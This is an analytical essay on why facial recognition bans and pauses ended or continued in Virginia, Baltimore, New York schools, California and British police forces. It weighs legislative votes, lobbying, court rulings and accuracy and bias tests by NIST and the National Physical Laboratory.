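The bill nearly failed. The Senate passed it 26 to 14 in February 2022, but the House defeated it 46 to 53 on March 3, according to LegiScan's *VA SB741* (2022). Delegates agreed the same day to reconsider it. Six days later, after amendments by Leftwich, the House passed it 54 to 42, and the Senate accepted the House version 27 to 13.

Both parties were divided. The Security Industry Association counted 31 Republicans and 23 Democrats in favor in the House, and 11 Republicans and 16 Democrats in the Senate. It described these votes as a majority of each party, but 23 was just under half of the 48 House Democrats. The Republican speaker, Todd Gilbert, voted no, as did McDougle, who had made the 2021 ban stricter and now called the technology dangerous.

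The Legislative Black Caucus was split. All its senators voted for the bill. In the House, its chairman, Lamont Bagby, opposed it, according to Biometric Update's *US continues lively debate over facial recognition and biometrics in law enforcement*. Cia Price also opposed it, citing Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit. Delegate Cliff Hayes, who said he had been profiled as a Black man, supported it, citing his 25 years of professional experience in the field.

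Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican elected in November 2021, sent the bill back with an amendment requiring more training. The ACLU of Virginia called his changes "inconsequential" and said nearly 900 people had emailed him to ask for a veto. On April 27 the House tied 49 to 49 on the changes, then approved them 50 to 46 in a second vote.

### What changed between 2021 and 2022

Improved accuracy does not explain the reversal well. Although NIST had reported since 2019 that the best search algorithms had no detectable demographic gap in false matches, every legislator who voted on the ban in 2021 supported it. The bill included the 98 percent rule by mid-February, before the House defeated it, so the rule alone did not win over the House.

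Supporters argued that the software was accurate. Surovell said police lineups have a 40 percent error rate and that facial recognition was much better. He was comparing witnesses' memories with software tested on good photographs. He also treated the two as alternatives, but police have often put the software's candidate into a lineup. Christian Quinn, a retired police major from Northern Virginia, told a committee that police had used the technology in thousands of cases with "no misidentifications or negative outcomes". He could only report errors that police had discovered, and elsewhere misidentifications have taken years to surface.

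Crime was a more immediate concern. According to the Security Industry Association, legislators discussed two recent cases in Northern Virginia, a serial killer and a murder at a cash machine. The association believed facial recognition searches could have helped in both. Police also lobbied for the bill. Five chiefs met Youngkin in March, as did sheriffs, the State Police and some critics of the bill, according to *Va. Law Enforcement Leaders Meet with Gov. Youngkin*, a notice from the state's police chiefs' association.

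The industry was much better organized than in 2021. Weiss (2022) reported that Clearview hired six lobbyists in Virginia and that its latest NIST results put it above the proposed threshold. The 2021 conditions had shut the company out. Surovell told Reuters that company lobbyists had come prepared this time, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*. In May the Security Industry Association (2022) gave Surovell and Leftwich its Legislator of the Year award. None of this shows that lobbying changed a particular vote, but the final law suited the industry because it dropped the exclusive control condition and allowed police to submit images to commercial databases for any permitted use.

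The 2021 election explains only part of the change. Republicans won the governorship and the House, and cast 31 of the 54 House votes for the bill. But no Senate seats were on the ballot that November, and the Senate still went from unanimous support for the ban to a two-to-one majority for replacing it. Some senators must have changed their minds or, as several lawmakers said, never meant the ban to last. The most likely reasons for the change are police demand, industry lobbying and the two crimes, and the accuracy rule probably made it easier to defend.

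### The 2025 review

The law ordered the state to analyze what police reported about their searches and recommend improvements. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025) contains no search totals or results from local police and makes no recommendations, because no police department had reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024.

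The agency then surveyed 199 local and campus police departments to find out why. Of the 154 that gave usable answers, 151 said they had not used facial recognition in those two years. Most often, they said they lacked the money, had never considered it, lacked the staff or did not need it for their cases. A few mentioned public distrust of surveillance or the difficulty of complying with the state's rules.

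Three departments had used facial recognition, and none had reported doing so. Two said that reporting could jeopardize ongoing investigations, and the third did not know about the requirement. The law did let departments withhold sensitive information, but it is hard to see how a count of searches alone would endanger a case. Nobody outside these departments knows how many searches they ran or whether any found the right person.

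Actual use may have been higher. Another 35 departments did not answer the survey, and the publication requirement applied to chiefs of police, so it is unclear whether sheriffs had to comply. The law also required the State Police to set up a procedure for local requests for help, so a department that relied on borrowed searches might have counted itself as a nonuser.

Even so, use appears to have fallen sharply. More than 30 Virginia agencies had used or tested Clearview before the ban, often without telling anyone. Clearview offered free trials, whereas the 2022 law required agencies to have a published policy, training and records. Bristol, a city of under 20,000 people, started a program in June 2025, after the period the review covered. Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept. launches facial recognition program under strict oversight* reports that only two employees could run searches,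 using Clearview's software.

### How the ban returned

The sunset clause took effect on July 1, 2026. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows the 2021 wording in force again for campus police. The 2022 law amended the section on local police in the same way, with the same expiry date, so their ban should have returned too. If it has, Bristol's program is now illegal, regardless of its results.

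The rules for the State Police, in the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, expired on the same date. The 2021 ban never covered the State Police, so the largest change may be that they are again subject to neither the ban nor the rules. Leftwich had used that situation as an argument for the bill.

The legislature did not renew the law in its 2026 session. The prosecutors' update lists it as expiring and includes no replacement among the year's new laws. The closest bill, described in PolicyRisk's *Law-enforcement agencies; use of certain technology & interrogation practices; forensic laboratory*, would have the state write model policies on police use of machine learning and audiovisual surveillance. The bill's summary does not mention facial recognition, and a House committee postponed the bill to 2027.

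Virginia's ban returned while 15 algorithms met the state's accuracy standard. This is evidence against the accuracy hypothesis, but it doesn't establish the opposite view, because nobody had to vote for the ban's return. There were only a handful of known users and the state review had no results to analyze, so there was little evidence to support renewal, and probably few departments wanted it.

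The lawmakers behind the two laws now disagree about license plate readers. Potomac Local News' *Virginia lawmakers push statewide ban on license plate readers* (2026) reports that Aird, now a senator, plans a 2027 bill to ban the readers statewide, while Surovell prefers tighter rules.

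## Baltimore and New York schools: moratoria with a built-in end

Virginia's ban came back in 2026 because the law that had replaced it expired without being renewed. In Baltimore, the ban itself had a sunset clause. The city barred most people from using facial recognition in 2021, and the ban ended on the last day of 2022 because the council did not vote to keep it. New York State paused the use of facial recognition in schools in December 2020, and that pause led to a 2023 order that forbids it with no end date.

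Both moratoria came with a date and a provision for a study. The main difference was what would happen if officials did nothing.

| | Baltimore | New York schools |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Residents, businesses and most city agencies | Public, private and charter schools |
| Date in the law | December 31, 2022 | July 1, 2022 |
| If officials did nothing | The ban ended | The ban continued |
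| What required a study | Keeping the ban | Lifting the ban |
| Who decided | The city council | The state education commissioner |
| Result | The ban expired without a finding | A study in August 2023, then a ban on facial recognition with no end date |

### Whom Baltimore's ban covered

Kristerfer Burnett, a Baltimore councilman, first proposed limits on facial recognition in 2020, but the bill died in committee. Residents already had reasons to distrust police surveillance. Police had used facial recognition to look for suspects during the 2015 unrest that followed Freddie Gray's death from an injury suffered in police custody. In 2020 a surveillance plane paid for by wealthy donors circled the city for six months. Accuracy was also part of the case for a ban. During the debate on Burnett's second bill, the public radio station WYPR (2021) reported that multiple studies had found that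 the technology misidentified people of color at higher rates.

The council passed that bill 13 to 2 in June 2021, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *City of Baltimore May Criminalize the Use of Facial Recognition Technologies* (2021). The law firm Hunton reports that the law was enacted on August 9 and took effect on September 8, so the ban lasted just under sixteen months.

The City of Baltimore's *Use of face surveillance technology prohibited* barred anyone, including companies and the city's own agencies, from obtaining, keeping, accessing or using a face surveillance system or any information from one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Baltimore City's Ban on Facial Recognition Now in Effect* (2021) explains that private violators faced a fine of up to $1,000 and up to 12 months in prison, while city agencies faced no penalty. Before Baltimore, only Portland, Oregon, had banned private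 use.

Baltimore's measure did not stop police facial recognition searches, although the trade publication Security Today's *Baltimore Council Says No to Facial Recognition* (2021) reported that it bound law enforcement and called it one of the strictest in the country. The Baltimore Police Department had been a state agency for more than 150 years, so the council had little power over it. The City of Baltimore's *Definitions* also excluded the Maryland Image Repository System, the state database that police search, which holds mugshots, photographs of prison inmates and driver's license photographs. Private users such as shopkeepers could be jailed for using the kind of software that city detectives used routinely.

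Baltimore police used facial recognition often during the moratorium. They received 811 match reports in 2022, its only full calendar year, according to Government Technology's *Baltimore Could Set New Guardrails for Facial Recognition*. New Orleans police, who had the city council's permission to use the technology, made 15 requests in nine months.

However, the ban may have restricted police purchases. According to Route Fifty's *What One City Hopes to Learn by Pausing Use of Facial Recognition* (2021), Burnett said it kept the department from acquiring new facial recognition tools. The department's chief of staff, Michelle Wirzberger, later complained that the ban had "eliminated the department's ability to acquire more effective technology". If they were right, the moratorium let police keep using their existing software but stopped them from replacing it with something more accurate.

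The definitions left another gap by excluding "surveillance technology", a term meant to cover tools such as license plate readers and street cameras. The city defined the term to include any software designed to process visual information that can be associated with an individual. Read literally, that includes facial recognition, so a business accused of breaking the ban could have argued that its software was exempt.

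### What the council needed to keep the ban

Under the City of Baltimore's *Termination of subtitle*, the council could extend the ban for five years only if it commissioned "an appropriate study", held public hearings, heard testimony and found that the ban remained in the public interest. It could let the ban end without taking any of these steps.

The ordinance did little to produce the evidence for such a finding. The City of Baltimore's *Annual report and assessment* required the technology director, by June 30 each year, to list each purchase of surveillance technology and explain how agencies used it. The director did not have to report error rates, the number of searches or the cases they helped to solve. The requirement also applied only to the city government, which did not then include the police.

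Burnett had planned for a task force to use the pause to consider guidelines for future use, a permanent ban and rules for businesses, he told Route Fifty. In 2022 he commissioned a research paper from a law clinic at the University of Baltimore, whose students compared the policies of Illinois, Massachusetts, Virginia and other states, according to Governing's *Baltimore Considers Facial Recognition Restrictions*. The comparison could help a council member write rules, but it could not show how accurate Baltimore's searches were or whether they solved crimes.

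A council committee held a hearing in October 2022, about ten weeks before the ban was due to expire. WYPR's *Baltimore City Council pushes forward facial recognition tech regulation for police* (2022) reports that Burnett cited a peer-reviewed study linking police adoption of facial recognition to more arrests of Black people and fewer arrests of white people. The study found an association, which does not prove that the software caused the change. It is also not evidence of inaccuracy, since the cause could be whom officers chose to search for.

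Burnett also made an accuracy argument, saying that the software recognized white and Asian men better because mostly white and Asian men had tested it. His claim about Asian men contradicts NIST's 2019 finding that false matches were more frequent for Asian faces.

Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association answered that police used the technology only to generate leads. Wirzberger asked for training, quality checks and reports to the council instead of a ban. Neither side is reported to have offered a test of the software Baltimore police were using.

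### An expiry without a finding

The council let the ban expire on December 31, 2022. The Baltimore City Department of Legislative Reference's *Police Ordinances* (2022), an edition of the city code with that date, marks the ban's former place as "Reserved".

"There isn't political will to maintain a permanent ban," Burnett told Baltimore Beat for its article *Baltimore could see more surveillance as facial recognition technology moratorium ends*. The city had just passed 300 homicides for the eighth year in a row, and he said many of his colleagues believed it needed more tools against violence. Police had also lobbied hard against the moratorium, though it had never specifically applied to them. None of these reasons has to do with improved software. Burnett still doubted such technologies made the city safer.

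Crime also drove the repeal in New Orleans, but there a majority had to vote for it, and opponents could publicly demand data from the police. Baltimore's ban expired under a sunset clause, without a repeal vote or the public questioning that could come with one. The lapse shows that the ban had too little support to be renewed, but not what most council members thought of the evidence.

The timing was also unlucky for Burnett. The ban expired the day before a charter amendment that voters had approved in November 2022 moved the police department from state to city control, on January 1, 2023. The change gave the council its first real claim to authority over the main user of the technology, but that authority was uncertain because another line in the charter still barred the city from interfering with the police commissioner's powers.

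### Attempts to regulate after the lapse

In May 2023 Burnett introduced two bills that would have regulated the technology without banning it. The Baltimore Banner's *Proposals to curb facial recognition could test Baltimore authority over police* reports that police would have needed council approval and public input before buying surveillance tools, and would have been barred from using facial recognition at protests or political rallies.

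By the time two committees discussed the bills that November, Burnett had scaled them back after comments from the city's law department. The revised bills would have let police use facial recognition only for the most serious crimes and required them to report how often they used it. The software would also have had to pass accuracy evaluations, a condition like the one Virginia adopted in 2022. Businesses would have had to post signs warning customers that by walking in, they consented to the collection of data on their appearance.

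The most troubling testimony was about secrecy. Andrew Northrup of the state public defender's office said that his colleagues knew of only "a fraction" of the 811 match reports from 2022, although the office represented a large share of defendants. He also described cases in which police had filed charges based on a match alone, which the police department denied. The committees also discussed a man in neighboring Baltimore County who had spent days in jail after an analyst using facial recognition misidentified him. His wife worked to convince police they had the wrong person.

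Maryland then acted before Baltimore did. The Tenth Amendment Center's *To the Governor* (2024) describes a state bill, since enacted, that prohibits live identification and searches based on sketches. The House had wanted a clause to stop local governments from setting stricter limits, but negotiators from the two chambers dropped it, so Baltimore could still go further.

Burnett's second bill would have created an advisory committee on surveillance and required more reporting. The Baltimore Banner reported that it fell one vote short in late October 2024, 547 days after its introduction. The police department's head of forensic science objected that the term "biometric data" might cover routine work at crime scenes and that officers often could not record a victim's race. Burnett offered amendments on the spot, but the two members who voted no said the process was too rushed. Burnett retired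 from the council that December.

### California's body cameras

California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras (AB 1215) also ended by default. Phil Ting, a Democratic assemblyman, sponsored it in 2019, and misidentification was central to his campaign. That summer the ACLU used Amazon's software to compare photographs of all 120 state legislators with mugshots, and it wrongly matched 26 of them, including Ting. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the match threshold too low. The law's findings cited errors affecting women, young people and people of color, but also likened face scanning to making everyone show identification at all times. The ban took effect in January 2020 for three years. A 2022 bill by Senator Steven Bradford to make it permanent failed, and the ban lapsed on January 1, 2023. Since the law did not require a study, California never determined whether the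 errors Ting had complained of were still a problem.

### The Lockport cameras

In New York, a single school district prompted the moratorium. Lockport, in the west of the state, spent $1.4 million on a live facial recognition system with 300 cameras. The system scanned people entering its schools, including pupils, and compared their faces with a list of people barred from school property.

The district switched the system on in January 2020, after meeting conditions set by state education officials. One condition, according to Time magazine, was that no students could be on the watchlist. The cameras still scanned students' faces, however, and could mistake them for somebody on the list. The condition also limited the system's usefulness, since a current student planning an attack could not be on the list.

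Parents and the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) sued the state Education Department for allowing the system. The NYCLU objected that Lockport had bought the cameras after very little public input, with state money that should have paid for laptops or other classroom technology. It also objected to scanning children as young as five. More accurate software would not have resolved any of these objections.

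The court never ruled on them because the case became moot after the legislature passed a moratorium, which Governor Andrew Cuomo signed in December 2020. Lockport had stopped using the system that year.

### A pause that lasted until the study

The moratorium went well beyond Lockport's cameras, barring schools from buying or using any technology that identifies people by physical or behavioral traits, including fingerprints, voice and gait (New York State Senate, *Use of biometric identifying technology in schools*). It made exceptions for fingerprint checks on job applicants and for systems that identify only employees who have consented in writing, personally or through their union.

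New York's school ban was to last until July 1, 2022, or until the education commissioner authorized the technology, "whichever occurs later". The commissioner could not authorize it until the state's Office of Information Technology Services had published a study. The study had not been published by July 2022, so the ban continued for another fifteen months. Under a clause like Baltimore's, facial recognition would have become legal again in schools that month, even without the study.

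The legislature also listed twelve topics the study had to cover. Three concerned accuracy or effectiveness: whether false identifications differed by race, sex, age and other traits, whether the technology protected students and staff, and how to audit its accuracy and fairness. Most of the others dealt with privacy, data sharing, security breaches, costs and public notice. The office also had to hold public hearings and seek the views of parents, teachers and experts in security, privacy and civil rights.

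### What the study found

The office published its study on August 7, 2023, after consulting interested parties and surveying the public, mainly parents. Most respondents thought the risks of biometrics in schools outweighed the benefits, and a majority saw no specific use the state should allow, according to Biometric Update's *Support for biometrics soft in New York schools*. Respondents most often mentioned privacy, discrimination, constitutional rights and waste of money. The survey is relevant to whether families consent to the software, but it can't establish how well the software works.

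The study relied on published research about accuracy, some of which suggested more false matches for people of color, women, children, the elderly, and transgender and nonbinary people. It also treated missed matches as a problem. One risk listed in American School & University's *New York state report urges schools to use caution* (2023) is that a technological error could lead a school to turn a student away.

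The study found larger problems with privacy and the effect on schools. *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings* (Foss, 2023) describes concerns that constant surveillance could harm the school climate and students' mental health, and that districts might lack the money and staff to protect the data. According to the study, fingerprint readers are less risky because they are harder to use without a person's knowledge or consent.

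It concluded that the risks of facial recognition "may outweigh any documented benefits" but did not recommend a complete ban. It accepted that safety concerns could justify scanning visitors, but doubted that scanning students was appropriate. It also saw a use for software that unlocks a laptop by checking the user's face against a single stored template, especially for young children who struggle with passwords.

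Parker, who had testified in Baltimore, said the study relied on outdated research. He told Foss that differences in false identifications between groups were "mostly a solved problem" and that the newest technologies no longer had them. That was true of some algorithms, but NIST's 2025 tests still showed very large differences in others.

Even an algorithm with no demographic gap would have produced mostly false alerts in a school, because people on the watchlist rarely turn up. If a school of 1,000 pupils scans each of them once a day for 180 days, it makes 180,000 scans. At one false alert for every 6,000 faces, the rate in the earlier example of a shopping street, that gives about 30 false alerts a year. If barred people try to enter twice that year, at most two of about 32 alerts will be correct. Software with a tenth as many false alerts would still produce about three, compared with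 at most two correct ones.

### The commissioner's order

On September 27, 2023, Education Commissioner Betty Rosa issued the order that ended the moratorium. Under the order (New York State Education Department, 2023), no school may buy or use facial recognition "unless and until" a commissioner issues a new order. Schools that had bought such systems with state bond money before the moratorium had to stop using them and certify that they had done so.

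Rosa's order kept the ban on facial recognition in New York schools but lifted it for most other biometric technology. Individual schools decide whether to use those other tools, and must consider privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and the views of parents. The Associated Press was therefore accurate in reporting that New York had banned facial recognition in schools, and so was the Security Industry Association in titling its article *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023).

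Rosa went further than the study on facial recognition, making no exception for scanning visitors. The state's definition of facial recognition includes tools that verify a person by their face, so her order also appears to ban unlocking a laptop that way. San Francisco had amended its own ban to avoid that result.

The New York ban is better described as indefinite, though it is often called permanent. Rosa wrote that the benefits did not outweigh the concerns "at this time", and a later commissioner could lift the ban without a legislative vote.

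### Whether accuracy or civil rights decided it

Rosa was concerned that facial recognition might produce a higher rate of false matches for some groups and that schools could use it without parental consent. She discounted its benefits because there was little information about real cases where it had detected and helped prevent violence.

More accurate software would have removed only the concern about false matches. Parents would still not have consented, and nobody would have shown that the cameras prevented attacks. If every parent had consented, Rosa could still have cited false matches and the lack of proven benefits, so neither accuracy nor consent was clearly decisive by itself. The missing evidence of benefit mattered either way, because even a modest risk is hard to justify for a gain that nobody has demonstrated. That is a dispute about efficacy, but it concerns the cameras' usefulness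 rather than their error rates.

The order's exception for employees suggests that accuracy mattered less than consent. Schools may still use biometric systems, including facial recognition, to identify only employees who have agreed in writing. Employees can belong to any of the groups for which Rosa feared more false matches, but they can refuse to be identified this way. The comparison isn't perfect, because a mistake at a staff entrance usually does less harm than a false alert about an intruder.

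Neither accuracy nor consent explains the order's treatment of voice and gait recognition well. Rosa wrote that the concerns about them were unknown because New York schools rarely or never used them, yet she let schools decide whether to adopt them. If she had cared mainly about accuracy, she would have wanted tests first, and if she had cared mainly about consent, she would have noticed that a camera can record how someone walks without asking. She seems to have banned the technology that had already caused a public dispute and left the others until they caused one.

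Robert Vecchio, the head of an association of Long Island school boards, told Newsday that he "would be cautious going forward until the technology improves". Under Rosa's reasoning, though, a commissioner who wanted to lift the ban would need evidence that cameras had prevented violence. New York schools can't produce that evidence while the ban lasts, so it would have to come from other states.

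The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025), a bill that Assembly members Simone and Shimsky introduced in March 2025, would ban nearly all biometric technology in schools with no end date. It would let students and staff log into devices with a fingerprint and keep the exceptions for employees. But it would delete the study requirement and the commissioner's power to authorize the technology, so only the legislature could allow a school to scan its pupils' faces again.

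## South Wales: a pause that ended after an accuracy test

In April 2023 South Wales Police announced that it would resume live facial recognition, citing the results of an independent test. No other case so far fits the accuracy hypothesis as well. But the force had paused because it lost a court case, not because a council had passed a ban, and it could start again once it judged that it had met the court's objections.

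### The ruling, ground by ground

South Wales Police led Britain's trials of the technology. It used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, usually with watchlists of 400 to 800 people, and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was not on a watchlist, was near the cameras twice, on a Cardiff shopping street and at a defense exhibition. He sued with the support of the campaign group Liberty, lost in 2019 and appealed on five grounds.

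In August 2020 three Court of Appeal judges accepted three of the five grounds of appeal in *R (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020).

| Bridges's ground | Result | The judges' reason | Could an accuracy test cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The intrusion on private life lacked a proper legal basis | Won | Officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where | No, the police needed clearer rules |
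| 2. The intrusion was disproportionate | Lost | The potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was slight | Nothing to cure |
| 3. The data protection assessment was inadequate | Won | Its authors had wrongly assumed that the intrusion was lawful | No, the police had to rewrite it |
| 4. A required policy document was inadequate | Lost | Both scans took place before the law required one | Nothing to cure |
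| 5. The force breached its equality duty | Won | It had never checked the software for racial or sex bias | Yes |

The first ground concerned what the judges called the "who" and "where" questions. The force's documents let officers put people on a watchlist if they wanted intelligence about them, which could mean anyone of interest to the police. On location, the force had written only that it had used the cameras at all types of event. An error-free system would also have failed on this ground, so the objection was about legitimacy. It was a narrow objection, because the police could meet it by writing rules, without a vote or anyone's consent.

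The second ground came closest to the objection that American campaigners made to mass scanning. Bridges's lawyers wanted the judges to weigh the effect on everyone who had walked past the cameras. The judges replied that a negligible effect does not gain weight because many people experience it: "It is not a question of simple multiplication." The judges therefore rejected the broadest objection to the scanning's legitimacy, at least in law, before anyone tested the software.

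The fifth ground rested on the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to consider whether their policies might disadvantage people of a particular race or sex. The force submitted a police officer's review of 290 alerts, 208 of them false. Nearly all the people in both the true and the false alerts were white, and the officer concluded that there was no bias that he had seen.

The judges pointed out that he did not know who had walked past without triggering an alert. In his figures, 98.5 percent of false alerts were for white people. If the crowd had been 99.5 percent white, non-white people would have been about three times as likely as white people to trigger a false alert.

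The vendor would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons. The force also argued that an officer reviews every alert, but the judges answered that people also make mistakes and that the officer's review did not excuse the failure to check.

The judges also noted no clear evidence that the software was biased. The force's fault was not trying to find out. They described the equality duty as one "of process and not outcome", so the force might have met it even with a poor test result, if it had considered that result seriously. According to the court's press summary, *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), the force did not plan to appeal.

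### What the laboratory tested

The force and London's Metropolitan Police hired the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) at the end of 2021, with money from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) gives the results for the version of NEC's software that both forces used.

The 405 volunteers, aged 12 to 76, came from agencies for film extras and from the police cadets. They included 170 white, 111 Black and 98 Asian people. They walked past police cameras during five real deployments in July and August 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. The laboratory later replayed the video against a test watchlist containing the volunteers' photographs and about 178,000 custody photographs, split equally among Asian, Black and white men and women.

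That watchlist was about 20 times as long as any that police had used. A long list produces enough false alerts to study, and Mansfield then scaled the results down to lists of 10,000 photographs, typical of London, and 1,000, typical of South Wales.

At a match threshold of 0.60, the software's default, the system recognized people on the watchlist in 89 percent of their walks past the cameras. It would raise a false alert for about one in 6,000 passers-by with the London list and one in 60,000 with the Welsh list. An earlier version recognized people on the watchlist 72 percent of the time and raised a false alert for one in 1,000 passers-by. About 7,000 people walked by in a day at the Cardiff deployment, so with the Welsh list the newer software would raise a false alert there about once every nine days.

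Hit rates varied less by race than by age and crowding. The system recognized Black women in 83 percent of their walks and everyone else in 90 percent. Mansfield classed this difference as not statistically significant, but chance would produce one at least this large 5.1 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff.

The gap in false alerts depended on the threshold. The table shows how many volunteers the software wrongly matched with someone on the long test watchlist.

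| Match threshold | Hit rate | Black volunteers wrongly matched | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 22 | 8 | 3 |

(The 89 percent hit rate at 0.60 came from looser settings for detecting faces, with which seven volunteers had false alerts.)

At a threshold of 0.56, Black volunteers were two-thirds of those wrongly matched but made only 29 percent of the walks, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Mansfield found no significant gap at thresholds of 0.60 and above, and he recommended that police use those where possible. The software still tended to give higher scores to pairs of Black strangers, but few of those scores reached 0.60.

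### How critics read the result

Big Brother Watch (2023), a campaign group, said that the study confirmed significant race and sex biases, which police could only mitigate by choosing the right settings. The group had a point about race, but the evidence on sex was weaker, since the software wrongly matched 16 women and 17 men at the lowest threshold.

The sample was also too small to show that the gap disappears at 0.60. None of the seven people wrongly matched at 0.60 was white, although white volunteers made 45 percent of the walks. If race made no difference, the chance of that would be 0.55 to the seventh power, or about 1.5 percent. This somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because the comparison was chosen after the results were known. But failing to find a significant difference among seven people is much weaker evidence than finding that there is none.

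Mansfield estimated that, with a London watchlist at a threshold of 0.60, the false match rate was about one in 4,300 for Black men, one in 4,600 for Asian men and one in 4,700 for Black women, but below one in 10,000 for the other three groups. With the shorter Welsh list, every group's rate fell below one in 100,000, so the study was much more reassuring about Cardiff than about London.

Other critics did not dispute the numbers. Liberty, which had supported Bridges, said more accurate facial recognition was "not a good thing" because it made people easier to track, according to National Technology News' *Activists hit back at police over decision to resume 'discriminatory' facial recognition*.

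### What the force cited when it resumed

Live scanning had returned to Cardiff before the test. Jacques (2022), in *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology*, reported that the force said the ruling had raised a "small number of policy areas". The force planned trial deployments from March 19, 2022, to make sure there was no risk of discrimination. When the laboratory collected its Cardiff data that August, police were searching for real suspects with the same cameras. The test thus ended a trial period, not the complete halt, which had ended a year earlier.

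The rules had also changed by then. According to the Open Rights Group's *South Wales Police state their case for using facial recognition*, the government amended the national code on surveillance cameras in August 2021 to reflect the judgment. The force revised its policies, and the College of Policing, the profession's standards body, issued guidance on live use. These changes addressed the first ground of the ruling, which no test could have resolved.

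On April 5, 2023, the force published the study and announced that it would resume live use. Its statement, in the South Wales Chronicle's *Commitment to facial recognition technology reaffirmed* (2023), cited the equality duty and said the evaluation showed "no risk" of a breach through bias or discrimination. This claim went beyond Mansfield's findings, which depended on the threshold and the length of the watchlist. The government went further, saying in a letter to a parliamentary committee, published by UK Parliament, that the laboratory's work demonstrated the technology's potential to "effectively eliminate bias in identification".

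It is uncertain whether the force fully satisfied the ruling. The closest answer is the High Court's April 2026 judgment in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), which concerned the Metropolitan Police. Officers had stopped Thompson, a Black community worker, after the software matched him with a photograph of his brother. Carlo directs Big Brother Watch.

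The judges upheld the London policy, which allows live scanning only at crime hotspots, in protective security operations or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be, and sets criteria for watchlists. Written rules can therefore fix the first defect in Bridges's case. But Thompson and Carlo made no claim under the equality duty, and the judges refused to admit expert reports on how well the cameras work because effectiveness was irrelevant to whether the policy was lawful. The ruling leaves open whether the 2023 study satisfied the duty. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants intended to appeal.

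### Why a test could end this pause

The test worked because the Court of Appeal had turned one objection into a factual question that laboratory testing could help answer, namely whether the force had done what it reasonably could to check the software for bias. The judges had already dismissed the objection to mass scanning, and the police could address the objection to their discretion by drafting rules.

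The police force wanted to resume and controlled the process. It commissioned the study, judged the result good enough and restarted the cameras. No elected council had voted for a ban, so no repeal was needed. The Welsh Liberal Democrats, who had no vote on the matter, objected in *South Wales Police Facial Recognition Technology Restart 'Wrong Move'* (2023) that legislation was still inadequate.

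The South Wales case supports only a limited version of the claim that better accuracy evidence ends bans. The study met a legal requirement, but it did not persuade Liberty or Big Brother Watch. If either group had held a veto, the cameras would probably have stayed off.

### Essex: a pause caused by a bias finding

Live facial recognition has since spread quickly. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that at least 13 British forces had used it by March 2026. London police moved from vans to cameras on street furniture in Croydon, where about 470,000 people passed the cameras in six months and police made 173 arrests. The police plan to bring such cameras to the West End by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

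Essex Police had meanwhile stopped using facial recognition. University of Cambridge researchers commissioned by the force had sent 188 actors past its cameras in Chelmsford. The system, made by Corsight AI, recognized only about half of those on the watchlist, and it was significantly more likely to recognize Black people than others.

False matches were rare, but four of the six people wrongly matched were Black, in a sample that was one-quarter Black. The researchers thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation. Mansfield's study also found four of six at a threshold of 0.60, but he did not consider this significant. On a simple calculation, chance would produce at least four Black people among six about 4 percent of the time in Essex and 6 percent in Mansfield's study, where Black volunteers made 29 percent of the walks, so the two results fall on either side of the 5 percent cutoff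 for significance.

Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) says that the force paused live facial recognition (LFR) after receiving the Cambridge study and got a second study, from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), three months later. NPL found no statistically significant bias at three thresholds. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* dates the pause to August 2025, attributes it to an audit by the data protection regulator, and puts the hit rate in NPL's test at 89 percent, far above the Cambridge figure. But NPL reused the volunteers and video from 2022 (National Physical Laboratory, 2026), so its test did not cover Essex's own cameras and streets.

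The force revised its procedures and resumed in April 2026. Corsight has since reported 57 arrests and no false matches in scans of 353,000 faces. As in South Wales, the force decided for itself when the evidence was good enough. Big Brother Watch (2026) complained that police had scanned 2.5 million faces before the problem became known.

### A bad result without a pause

Police reacted differently when the laboratory found bias in the software that forces use for retrospective searches of the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, police were confident that their training and procedures protected the public. In 2020, the Court of Appeal had rejected a similar argument from a force that had never tested its software. This time police had test results and had updated their equality assessments,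 and the searches continued.

The government asked the police inspectorate to check those safeguards. Its November 2026 report found that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some made too few further inquiries before acting. Wilding and Booth describe how police arrested a man for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after the software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

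### The planned law

The government announced legislation on November 4, 2026, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The legislation would let police use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. The judges in Bridges's case had suggested a similar link between the watchlist and the location. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop forces that break the rules, and police technologies would need independent tests for bias by age, sex and race.

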